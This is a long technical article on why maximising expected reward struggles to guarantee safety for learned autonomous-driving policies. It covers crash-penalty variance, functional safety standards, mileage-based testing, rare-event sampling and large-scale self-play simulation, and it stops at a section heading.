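# Safety guarantees for learned driving policies: alternatives to maximising expected reward

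## Driving policies, expected reward and the meaning of functional safety

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that decides how to move, given what the vehicle knows about its surroundings. Sensors and perception software first locate other vehicles, pedestrians and kerbs, and read the traffic lights. The policy uses this information to choose a manoeuvre, a trajectory or a control command, which the steering, brakes and motor carry out. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules or train it from data. Training appeals to them because so much of driving is negotiation, such as merging into a dense lane or edging into a junction, and rules written for every case tend to be too simple. However, nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network whether it will ever do something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of another vehicle.

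Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, adjusts the policy until its average score stops rising. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that this average is poorly suited to ensuring safety because crashes are too rare to affect it much. They wrote that the remedy had to be "a new architectural design and formalism of the system" rather than a numerical trick. Researchers have since proposed many such designs, from planners with fixed constraints to monitors that take over the controls. Comparing them requires several terms, some of which have different meanings in different papers.

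### An overtaking manoeuvre as a decision problem

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. At each time step $t$, the policy receives a state $s_t$, which contains the positions and speeds of the lorry and any oncoming traffic, the lane markings, and the car's own motion. It returns an action $a_t$, which might be as coarse as "pull out" or as fine as a steering angle. The car moves, the other drivers act, and the policy receives a new state. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues simulated, this cycle repeats ten times a second and an episode lasts about 250 steps, or 25 seconds.

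In reinforcement learning, the full record of an episode, $(s_1,a_1),\ldots,(s_T,a_T)$, is called a trajectory and written $\bar s$. Motion planners use the same word for a car's planned path over the next few seconds, so "drive" is a less ambiguous word for the record. A reward function $R$ gives each drive a number. In the 2016 paper's overtaking example, every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, with smooth, completed overtakes near the top and drives spent behind the lorry lower down. A drive that ends in an accident scores $-r$, where $r$ is a large number the designer must choose.

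A single policy produces many different drives, since traffic varies and the policy itself usually picks its actions with some randomness during training. The quantity to maximise is therefore an average, the expected reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim P_\theta}\,[R(\bar s)]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network) and $P_\theta$ the probabilities of the resulting drives. If 80 of 100 overtakes score 0.9 and the other 20 score −0.5, the average is 0.62, and a change to the policy counts as an improvement exactly when it raises this average. An accident's score is included in the same average, weighted by the accident's probability.

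No computer can run through every possible drive, so a policy gradient method estimates the slope of the expected reward from a sample. A simulator runs the current policy, and for each drive the training program computes

$$g(\bar s)=R(\bar s)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_1\mid s_1)+\cdots+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s_T)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum in brackets is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the actions just taken become more likely. Multiplying by $R$ makes a high-scoring drive pull the parameters towards its actions and a negative one push them away.

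Averaged over all drives, this expression equals the true slope. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this holds without the usual Markov assumption, that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This matters on a road, where the next state also depends on what other drivers intend. But the estimate from any one drive can be far off, and the technical core of the 2016 argument is that huge penalties for very rare accidents make these estimates vary much more.

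### Faults, insufficiencies and bad decisions

Suppose the car hits an oncoming van while overtaking the lorry. The cause may be a fault, such as a memory error that deletes the van from the list of tracked objects or a bug that sends the wrong steering command. It may be a limit of the sensors, such as when spray from the lorry hides the van even though every component works as intended. Or the system may have the van's distance and speed right, and the policy pulls out anyway.

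In the car industry, functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and the standard for it is ISO 26262. The standard grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which determine failure-rate targets for hardware and processes for specifying, writing and testing software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules of the driving-technology company Mobileye. The paper accepts functional safety as necessary but points out that a car with perfect hardware and faithfully executed code can still crash if the logic in the code is bad. It calls the missing property nominal safety, which means that the vehicle makes safe decisions, assuming that hardware and software run without error.

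The gap arises because ISO 26262 assumes that the functional specification is safe and examines only deviations from it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Under ISO 26262, if the specification does not require the car to slow down for potholes, then hitting one at speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety requirement for it.

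They also find the standard a bad fit for components whose error rate never reaches zero, since it expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Their example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres with a longitudinal error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets that requirement with certainty, and enough testing will always find a violation.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), complements ISO 26262. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies may lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of its electrical and electronic parts. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

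ISO 21448 covers the van hidden by spray. It also covers the bad decision to pull out, on the reading of Werling and colleagues, who take the standard to include hazardous behaviour that arises in perception and in decision making. The standard is thus wider than nominal safety, and it appeared five years after the RSS paper criticised the lack of a standard for safe decision making. Still, ISO describes it as a general argument framework with guidance on design, verification and validation, which is different from a rule about how large a gap in oncoming traffic must be.

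Some faults do not fit clearly under either standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of camera, radar and lidar faults, puts a firmware crash under ISO 26262 and dirt on a radar cover under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the camera falls between the two.

The 2016 paper uses "functional safety" throughout, but its examples are constraints that keep the planned path on the roadway and away from the place where another vehicle will be at about the same time. Neither concerns a hardware failure or a software bug. The term mostly means what the same group called nominal safety a year later, so in that vocabulary the paper's thesis is that maximising expected reward cannot secure nominal safety. The loose usage is partly excusable, since Werling and colleagues note that outside the car industry functional safety does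 include the definition of a safe intended function. They avoid both labels because the automotive usage misleads people.

### What a guarantee can mean

The 2016 paper states that its architecture will "always ensure functional safety", and later proposals also offer guarantees. These guarantees differ greatly in strength.

The strongest safety guarantee is that the car will never be in a crash. No policy can guarantee this while other people share the road, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) illustrate with a drawing of a car boxed in on all sides on a multi-lane road. Any of its neighbours can hit it, and it has nowhere to go. They define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and no action in the boxed-in position qualifies. Forbidding the position would amount to not driving at all, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to it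 sooner or later.

A proof can give a weaker, conditional guarantee that no violation occurs as long as stated assumptions about sensing, the vehicle and other road users hold. The simplest case in the 2017 paper is one car following another on a single lane. The rear car will never hit the front car if it keeps a certain distance and brakes in a certain way when the distance becomes too short, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than an assumed maximum. If the front car does brake harder, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. Assuming a higher maximum makes such exceptions rarer but requires a longer gap. If the designer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic would stop flowing.

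The value of a conditional guarantee also depends on what counts as a violation. Under RSS, a car violates the guarantee only if it *causes* an accident. If a reckless driver rams a boxed-in car, the guarantee still holds, even if the people inside are injured or killed.

Other claims put an upper bound on the probability of a violation per hour or per encounter. Werling and colleagues give a worked example with a camera, a lidar and a radar that trigger the brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate.

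That hundredfold reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, and weather that degrades two of them at once would undo it. A probabilistic claim therefore has conditions too, though less visible ones, and a conditional proof does not show how often its conditions fail. The 2017 paper tries to provide both a proof that the planner causes no accident and a separate bound on dangerous sensing errors.

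### The figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour

The bound that recurs in this debate is one fatality per billion hours of driving. The RSS paper puts the probability of a fatal accident for human drivers at $10^{-6}$ per hour, with a general reference to public accident statistics in the United States. It then supposes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives $10^{-9}$. A footnote adds that the estimate is inspired by the fatality rate of air bags and by aviation standards, and that $10^{-9}$ is the probability that a wing spontaneously comes off an aircraft in mid-air.

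If a million cars each drive for one hour a day, the human rate means about one fatal accident a day, while the proposed rate means one every thousand days, or a little under three years. Such a low rate is hard to check by driving, because the fleet would cover a billion hours in those thousand days, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

The 2016 paper also uses $10^{-9}$, but as a limit on a different quantity, the probability that a drive contains an accident, fatal or not. A car driving continuous 25-second episodes would complete 144 in an hour, so the 2016 figure corresponds to roughly $1.4\times10^{-7}$ accidents per hour.

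Neither is a legal limit. The RSS paper introduces its target with "it is reasonable to assume" and justifies it by analogy with other machines that people already trust with their lives. Legal requirements are set elsewhere, for example in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the EU. BMW aimed for a "positive risk balance" in its Level 3 system, meaning roughly that the system should prevent more harm than it causes, and obtained regulatory approval on that basis. This is a much weaker requirement than a thousandfold improvement. A safety design that falls short of $10^{-9}$ may therefore still be good enough for some purpose, but its makers have to specify that purpose.

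### How driving policies are trained in 2026

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the field up to June 2026, finds that imitation of human or expert drivers remains the dominant source of training signal, with reinforcement learning less prominent. The review covers end-to-end models, which are trained as a whole for the final driving task, from sensor data to a trajectory or a command, even if they keep intermediate representations such as maps of occupied space. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains the network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Small errors then carry the car into situations that the expert never got into and that the recordings don't cover. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats imitation as a way to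 get a policy started and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it towards long-term goals, the same order that the 2016 paper used for its merging task. Some recent systems add a last stage of training with rewards for safety, progress and comfort, or with human judgements of which trajectory is better. The 2016 objection also applies to imitation, which fits a policy to a mass of examples in which dangerous events hardly occur, and the survey lists fragility in those events among imitation's main limitations. For diffusion policies, a newer type of model that generates candidate trajectories by refining random noise, it names guarantees under hard constraints as one of the two main bottlenecks, along with sampling time.

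## Why a large crash penalty does not make a policy safe

In 2016 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that an accident penalty $r$ large enough to stop a policy from crashing would make the policy unmanageably hard to train. Their argument applies to the obvious fix in the overtaking example, which is to raise $r$ until the crashes stop.

### How large the penalty must be

Let $p$ be the probability that a drive contains an accident. The expected reward is then

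$$\mathbb{E}[R]=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{no accident}]-pr$$

The crash penalty $r$ affects expected reward only through the product $pr$, where $p$ is the probability of an accident. If $pr$ is tiny, a policy that occasionally causes an accident can still score higher than a defensive one because it completes more overtakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$ to hold the accident probability to $p$. For their target of $p=10^{-9}$, the penalty must be well over a billion, whereas ordinary drives score between −1 and 1.

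Suppose a completed overtake scores 1, an abandoned one 0, and a crash $-r$. A defensive policy completes 90% of its overtakes and never crashes, so its expected reward is 0.9. A reckless policy completes every overtake except one in a million, which ends in a crash, so its expected reward is about $1-r/1{,}000{,}000$. With $r=1{,}000$, the reckless policy scores 0.999, even though a crash cancels the reward from a thousand completed overtakes. The two policies tie at $r=100{,}000$, and the defensive one scores higher only if the penalty is larger than that.

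The two policies tie when the penalty is a tenth of $1/p$, because reckless driving gains only a tenth of a point per drive. Ordinary scores span 2 points, so a penalty of about $2/p$ always ranks a crash-free policy above one that crashes with probability $p$ or more. The penalty therefore doesn't need to be "much larger than $1/p$", but $2/p$ is still two billion at the target crash probability of one in a billion.

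Researchers have often set crash penalties far too low for even modest safety. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine published reward functions and compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. Even for the strictest function, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but for the other eight, even perfect training would not have been enough to make the car safe.

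### What the penalty does to the variance

Raising $r$ makes the score of a single drive a very noisy guide to the average. The variance of $R$ is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2$. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the first term, and the other drives cannot contribute less than zero, so $\mathbb{E}[R^2]\ge pr^2$. The mean lies within $1-p$ of $-pr$, so its square is at most $(pr+1-p)^2$. Subtracting gives Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper:

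$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

The approximation holds for small $p$ and $r\ge 1/p$, because the subtracted square is then at most $4p$ times the first term.

When the two policies tie in the overtaking example, the reckless policy's reward has a variance of about $10^{-6}\times 10^{10}=10{,}000$, or a standard deviation of 100. The average of $n$ drives has a standard error of $100/\sqrt n$, so estimating the expected reward with a standard error of 0.01 takes $10^8$ drives. At 25 seconds each, that is nearly 80 years of driving. The defensive policy's variance is 0.09, so the same precision takes 900 drives, or a little over six hours.

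A smaller batch gives a misleading estimate. In about 99% of batches of 10,000 drives, the reckless policy has no crash and averages exactly 1. Nearly all the other batches contain one crash and average about −9. The true value is 0.9, and more careful arithmetic would not correct either estimate. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. If the designer divides every score by 100,000, the variance falls to $10^{-6}$, but the difference between a completed and an abandoned overtake also shrinks, to 0.00001, so the required number of drives stays the same.

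Lemma 3 concerns the reward, but training uses the gradient of the average reward. A crash also enters the gradient estimate with the full weight of the penalty, because $R$ multiplies each drive's contribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a program that cannot estimate the average reward is unlikely to be able to estimate how that average changes with the policy.

### Why subtracting a baseline only moves the problem

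Policy gradient methods have a standard remedy for noisy estimates, called baseline subtraction. If every drive in a batch scores between 0.8 and 1, every drive pulls the parameters towards its own actions, and training has to learn from slight differences in the strength of the pull. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 makes the better drives pull and the worse ones push. The estimate becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R(\bar s)-b_t\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

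The gradient estimate stays correct on average as long as the baseline $b_t$ does not depend on the action $a_t$ or on anything that happens afterwards. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's average contribution is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

The baseline that reduces the variance most solves a set of linear equations whose coefficients are averages over drives, and some of these averages contain $R$. The training program has to estimate them from sampled drives, so the rare score of $-r$ disturbs the baseline too. In the overtaking example, a program that used the batch average as its baseline would subtract 1 from each score in most batches of 10,000 drives and −9 in a few. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the method exchanges a very high variance in the reward for an equally high variance in the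 baseline constants. Even a perfectly known constant would reduce the variance little, since subtracting 0.9 changes a crash score of −100,000 only to −100,000.9.

Some recent training methods use the average reward of a small group of samples as the baseline, and they have a related weakness. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) documents it in a model that answers questions about driving scenes but does not control a vehicle. The training program sampled eight answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the others in its group. By the end of training, all eight rewards within each group were identical, so the model learned nothing more, even from hard questions that it got wrong all eight times. A driving policy trained this way would also learn nothing from eight overtakes that all received the same score, even if it crashes once in a million drives.

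Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the problem must be solved by a redesign "rather than through numerical conditioning tricks". Their design puts the safety constraints outside the learned part of the policy.

### Waiting for a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) also give an argument that does not depend on variance. A policy with accident probability $p$ has one accident in every $1/p$ drives on average. They infer that any algorithm that optimises expected reward needs at least $1/p$ sampled drives. At $p=10^{-9}$ and 25 seconds per drive, that is almost 800 years of driving.

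An untrained policy crashes often, so the program has plenty of crashes to learn from. As the policy improves, crashes become rarer. The basic policy gradient method can't make up the shortage by reusing earlier crashes, because it needs a new sample of drives from the current policy after each change to the parameters.

This count is more fundamental than the variance. If the designer raises $r$ far above the value at which the two policies tie in the overtaking example, the difference between their expected rewards grows roughly in proportion to $r$, but so does the standard deviation. The number of drives needed to tell the policies apart therefore levels off. Separating them by three standard errors takes about $9/p$ drives, or nine million, whether $r$ is ten million or ten billion.

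A larger crash penalty makes everything else harder to learn. Suppose two policies both crash once in a million drives, but one scores 0.01 more because it drives more smoothly. With a crash penalty $r$ of ten million, the variance of the reward per drive is $10^8$, so it takes $10^{12}$ drives to reduce the standard error to 0.01, which is still as large as the difference between the policies. This is a good reason on its own to keep comfort and collision avoidance out of the same average.

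Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the noise to ordinary driving instead. They divide the training data into critical events, from which the program can learn to improve safety, and normal events, whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero but add noise. If one event in a million is critical, training on critical events alone would reduce the variance at least a millionfold. This result assumes that the squared size of an event's gradient is unrelated to whether the event is critical, which Liu and Feng consider plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. A huge crash penalty breaks the assumption, because crashes then produce by far the largest gradients. Their theorem therefore does not apply to the case in Lemma 3, where the rare events themselves cause the noise.

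Crashes are only part of the critical data. A near miss shows what the car did right, and the program needs data from both crashes and near misses to estimate the gradient accurately. Near misses are more common than crashes, so $1/p$ can overstate how long the program takes to get useful information, provided that the reward for a near miss differs from the reward for an uneventful drive.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a reward of this denser kind. It combines a large collision penalty with a continuous score that signals danger before a collision, and it reports that the agent still learned safe policies with the collision penalty set to zero. This shows that a policy can learn to avoid danger without a large penalty, but it is not evidence about crash rates near $10^{-9}$, which the denser score does not measure. The paper's mathematical guarantee is that training improves the expected reward,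 not that the policy is safe. Extra rewards can also distort the goal. One reward function that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### The same count when testing a finished car

Someone who tests a finished policy by driving it faces the same scarcity of crashes. In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an event with probability $p<0.1$ and draw $1/p$ independent samples. The probability that the event never occurs is

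$$(1-p)^{1/p}\ \ge\ e^{-2}\ \approx\ 0.135$$

The proof uses the inequality $1-x\ge e^{-2x}$, which is loose for small $x$. For rare events the true value is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If a car causes one fatal accident every $10^9$ hours on average, a tester who drives it for $10^9$ hours therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing none, and in that case could not tell it from a car that never causes any.

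To be 95% confident that the rate of fatal accidents is below $p$ per hour, a tester needs about $3/p$ hours without one, because $(1-p)^n$ falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. The 2017 paper gives a minimum of 30 billion miles, which corresponds to $1/p$ hours at 30 miles an hour. The 95% requirement is three times that, or 90 billion miles. RAND, a research organisation that studied the same problem in 2016, puts all driving in the United States at nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a test fleet would have to drive about 3% of that distance without a fatal accident.

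Matching human drivers is less demanding. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND calculation that it takes 275 million failure-free miles to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, which agrees with the $3/p$ rule. The 2017 paper's human rate of one fatal accident per million hours is equivalent to 3.3 per 100 million miles at 30 miles an hour. This is about three times RAND's figure, but the difference is too small to affect an argument about factors of a thousand.

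*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the mileage estimates of RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism does not apply to the 2017 lemma, because its proof multiplies the probabilities of event-free samples without using a Gaussian.

Companies can collect evidence faster by counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver has to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car tested on quiet roads will have few disengagements. They add that the relation between an "almost accident" and an accident probably does not hold in difficult, rare cases. This second objection also applies to training a policy on near misses.

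They also argue that any change to the planning software means the test miles must be driven again. The car's behaviour affects what other drivers do, so recordings made with the old software do not show how traffic would respond to the new version. Even a one-line change might introduce a failure that never occurred in the first 30 billion miles.

Evidence gathered before a software update can keep some value afterwards, but someone must justify how much. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who reworked RAND's problem with colleagues argues that test miles add to confidence developers already have, since nobody builds such a vehicle without extensive precautions. The researcher agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that nothing relevant changes between the test and later use.

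### What a sufficient penalty would achieve

Lemma 3 shows that the policy with the highest expected reward is hard to find, but it does not show that this policy would be unsafe. In the overtaking example, the defensive policy ranks first with any crash penalty above 100,000, and the only difficulty is estimating the scores.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a more general result for deterministic settings, where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. A car that has crashed receives $-C$ at every later step. Every optimal policy then chooses a safe action whenever one exists, provided that

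$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards per step. The discount factor $\gamma<1$ reduces the weight of each later step, and $H$ is the largest number of steps by which a car can delay a crash it can no longer avoid. With ordinary rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=30$ (three seconds at ten steps per second), $C$ only has to exceed about 1.7, which adds up to a discounted total penalty of about 170 over all later steps.

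The figure is far below a billion because, in a deterministic world, an unsafe action always ends in a crash. If pulling out into a tight gap causes a crash once in a million attempts, the penalty has to be larger to outweigh the gains from the other 999,999. Thomas and colleagues observe that an algorithm without a model of how the world responds must usually commit some violations before it learns to avoid them. Their algorithm learns such a model and uses it to look ahead.

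Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, likewise prove that any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal controller safe in a deterministic system, if an unavoidable failure always arrives within a fixed time. However, the result covers only a requirement of zero risk. In one of their examples, a controller can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward of 1, and the designer will accept failure 10% of the time. The optimal controller always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two scores the same, so no penalty reliably produces the 10% failure rate.

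This limitation matters on the road because the boxed-in car cannot reach zero risk whatever it does. The designer therefore has to tolerate some risk, and a penalty is a poor way to set how much. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds when the controller is a neural network, and they warn that very large penalties can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

The sampling argument is narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. It applies to drives sampled from the policy's own distribution, where crashes are as rare as the policy makes them. It does not rule out programs that seek out dangerous situations and correct for having done so, or simulators that produce very many drives.

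The difficulty of learning from rare crashes does not show that a different architecture needs no evidence about them. The 2017 lemma applies to any car, whether a neural network or a planner with fixed constraints makes its decisions, so a tester who relies on mileage alone needs the same $3/p$ hours for both. A proof about the planner can replace some of those hours, but someone still has to find out how often the proof's assumptions fail.

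## Whether rare-event sampling and large-scale simulation answer the argument

A developer can use a simulator to get crashes more often than they occur on the road. The simulator can produce dangerous drives on purpose, or it can run so fast that even rare crashes turn up often. Both methods challenge the premise that training includes only one crash in every $1/p$ drives.

### Oversampling dangerous drives

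Importance sampling lets a program study dangerous drives without overstating how common they are. Let $P$ be the distribution of drives in ordinary traffic. The simulator draws its drives from a different distribution $Q$, called the proposal, in which other cars cut in or brake hard more often. To correct for this, the program gives each drive a weight, $w(\bar s)=P(\bar s)/Q(\bar s)$. The weighted average then recovers the ordinary crash probability:

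$$p=\mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim Q}\bigl[w(\bar s)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{crash}\}\bigr]$$

This holds for any proposal that can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can produce.

Suppose the probability of a crash is $10^{-6}$ per drive, and the proposal raises it to 10% in simulation, with each simulated crash given a weight of $10^{-5}$. A simulated drive then contributes $10^{-5}$ with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so the standard deviation of its contribution is three times the mean. The relative error after $n$ drives is $3/\sqrt n$, which is 10% for 900 drives. Ordinary sampling needs about $10^8$ drives for the same precision.

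The same weights can correct a gradient estimate. In the overtaking example, a crash score of −100,000 would enter the average as −1, which is no larger than an ordinary score.

But the uniform weight requires a proposal that raises the frequency of every kind of crash by the same factor, and nobody can build one without already knowing how the car fails. Suppose half the crashes happen when another car cuts in and half when a pedestrian steps out, but the designer thinks only of the first kind. The proposal makes cut-in crashes happen in 10% of drives and leaves pedestrian crashes at their natural rate. After 900 drives, the estimated crash probability will almost certainly be about $5\times10^{-7}$, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. The chance that those drives include even one pedestrian crash is about 1 in 2,200, so the data would not reveal the mistake.

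Long drives cause another problem, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the proposal changes the other drivers' behaviour only slightly, so that the squared weight of one step averages 1.05 instead of 1. Over 250 independent steps, the squared weight of the drive averages $1.05^{250}$, or about 200,000, and a few drives with very large weights dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this growth in variance is why most importance-sampling tests of automated vehicles cover only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

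### Searching for a good proposal

A program can also search for the proposal. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the cross-entropy method to do this. The program simulates a batch of drives and picks out the most dangerous, for instance the worst 1%. It then shifts the proposal towards the conditions that produced them, and repeats the process.

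They tested it on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California, with five other vehicles around the test car. To model ordinary traffic, they trained neural networks to imitate human drivers recorded on that road. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the network that drove them. It learned to box in the test car and to speed up the vehicles behind it by about 20%.

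The gain was modest. For one of the cars they tested, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100,000 drives from the learned proposal to estimate the probability of a dangerously short time to collision, and got 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary drives gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. Across their experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, whereas the idealised example above cuts the number of drives by a factor of about 100,000. The search for the proposal took another 500,000 drives.

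That experiment measured the risk of a finished policy. Training is harder because the policy keeps changing, and a proposal that exposes the current policy's failures may miss those of a later version. Liu and Feng suggest training only on critical events, but this requires identifying them first. Even a drive that ends in a crash may include a long stretch with nothing to learn from before another driver does something dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to testing in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can actively uncover a vehicle's failures.

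Some training methods store past experience and can replay the dangerous parts more often, as *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) does with high-risk moments. The program can then learn from the same crash many times, which removes one of the difficulties in the 2016 argument. Replay can't help with a kind of crash that has never occurred in the simulator.

### Training on 1.6 billion kilometres

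The strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading of the 2016 argument comes from large-scale simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. A single neural network controls every road user and learns from what happens to each one, a method known as self-play. Training maximises an ordinary expected reward, with bonuses for reaching goals and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The policy uses no recordings of human driving and has no separate safety component.

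A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to under $8,000 for the full run. Gigaflow takes 19 hours to simulate the almost 800 years of driving required by the 2016 argument at $p=10^{-9}$.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also vary the reward weights among simulated road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. Up to 5% of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. Dangerous situations therefore come up more often than on real roads, as they do under importance sampling, but the simulation has no importance weights to restore their natural frequency.

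The training program also discards samples in which an action turned out about as well as predicted, up to 80% of the total. Late in training, most driving is uneventful and the network learns almost nothing from it. The 2016 paper treats this kind of numerical remedy as inadequate, but here it speeds up learning considerably.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a long simulated test, the trained policy averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million km between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. That figure omits unreported minor bumps, and including them would make the policy compare even better. But the policy had an easier task, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances,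 let it act more often and set every road user, all copies of the same policy, to put safety first.

The result converts to one incident in about 22 million 25-second drives, or $p\approx4.5\times10^{-8}$, which is about 45 times the 2016 limit of $10^{-9}$. The claim that a program needs at least $1/p$ drives still holds, since training used the equivalent of 12 billion drives, but the cost of those drives has changed.

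The policy did much worse in traffic it had not helped to create. Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, places the policy in short scenes where the other vehicles follow the paths of real drivers while a simple formula sets their speed. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and attributed only five to their policy and the rest to the formula or to scenes that began with a collision. The benchmark is noisy. Sisask and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.61% for replayed human drives, compared with 0.43% for the Gigaflow policy.

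Even so, at 8 to 14 seconds each, the scenes total 98 to 172 hours of driving, so five at-fault collisions amount to one every 20 to 34 hours. This rate would overstate the risk of ordinary driving because the scenes contain many merges and unprotected turns, but it is still thousands of times higher than one incident in 17.5 years. The number of years between incidents depends heavily on the other road users in the simulation.

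Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but the better of their two policies collided in 2.2% of the Waymax scenes, about five times as often as the Gigaflow policy. Their networks had a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and one trained on 57 years of driving and the other on 630, so the result does not refute the original. But it does show that self-play by itself is not enough, and they conclude that their collision rates are too high for real roads.

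Other groups are extending the method to end-to-end models, which need images rather than lists of positions and speeds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *Pictura* (2026) each add fast rendering to a self-play simulator so that every simulated driver gets its own camera view. The first argues that the images need not be photorealistic if they preserve the information needed for planning. Companies also use self-play, and Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its use for automated trucks.

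### A simulator validated for a different policy

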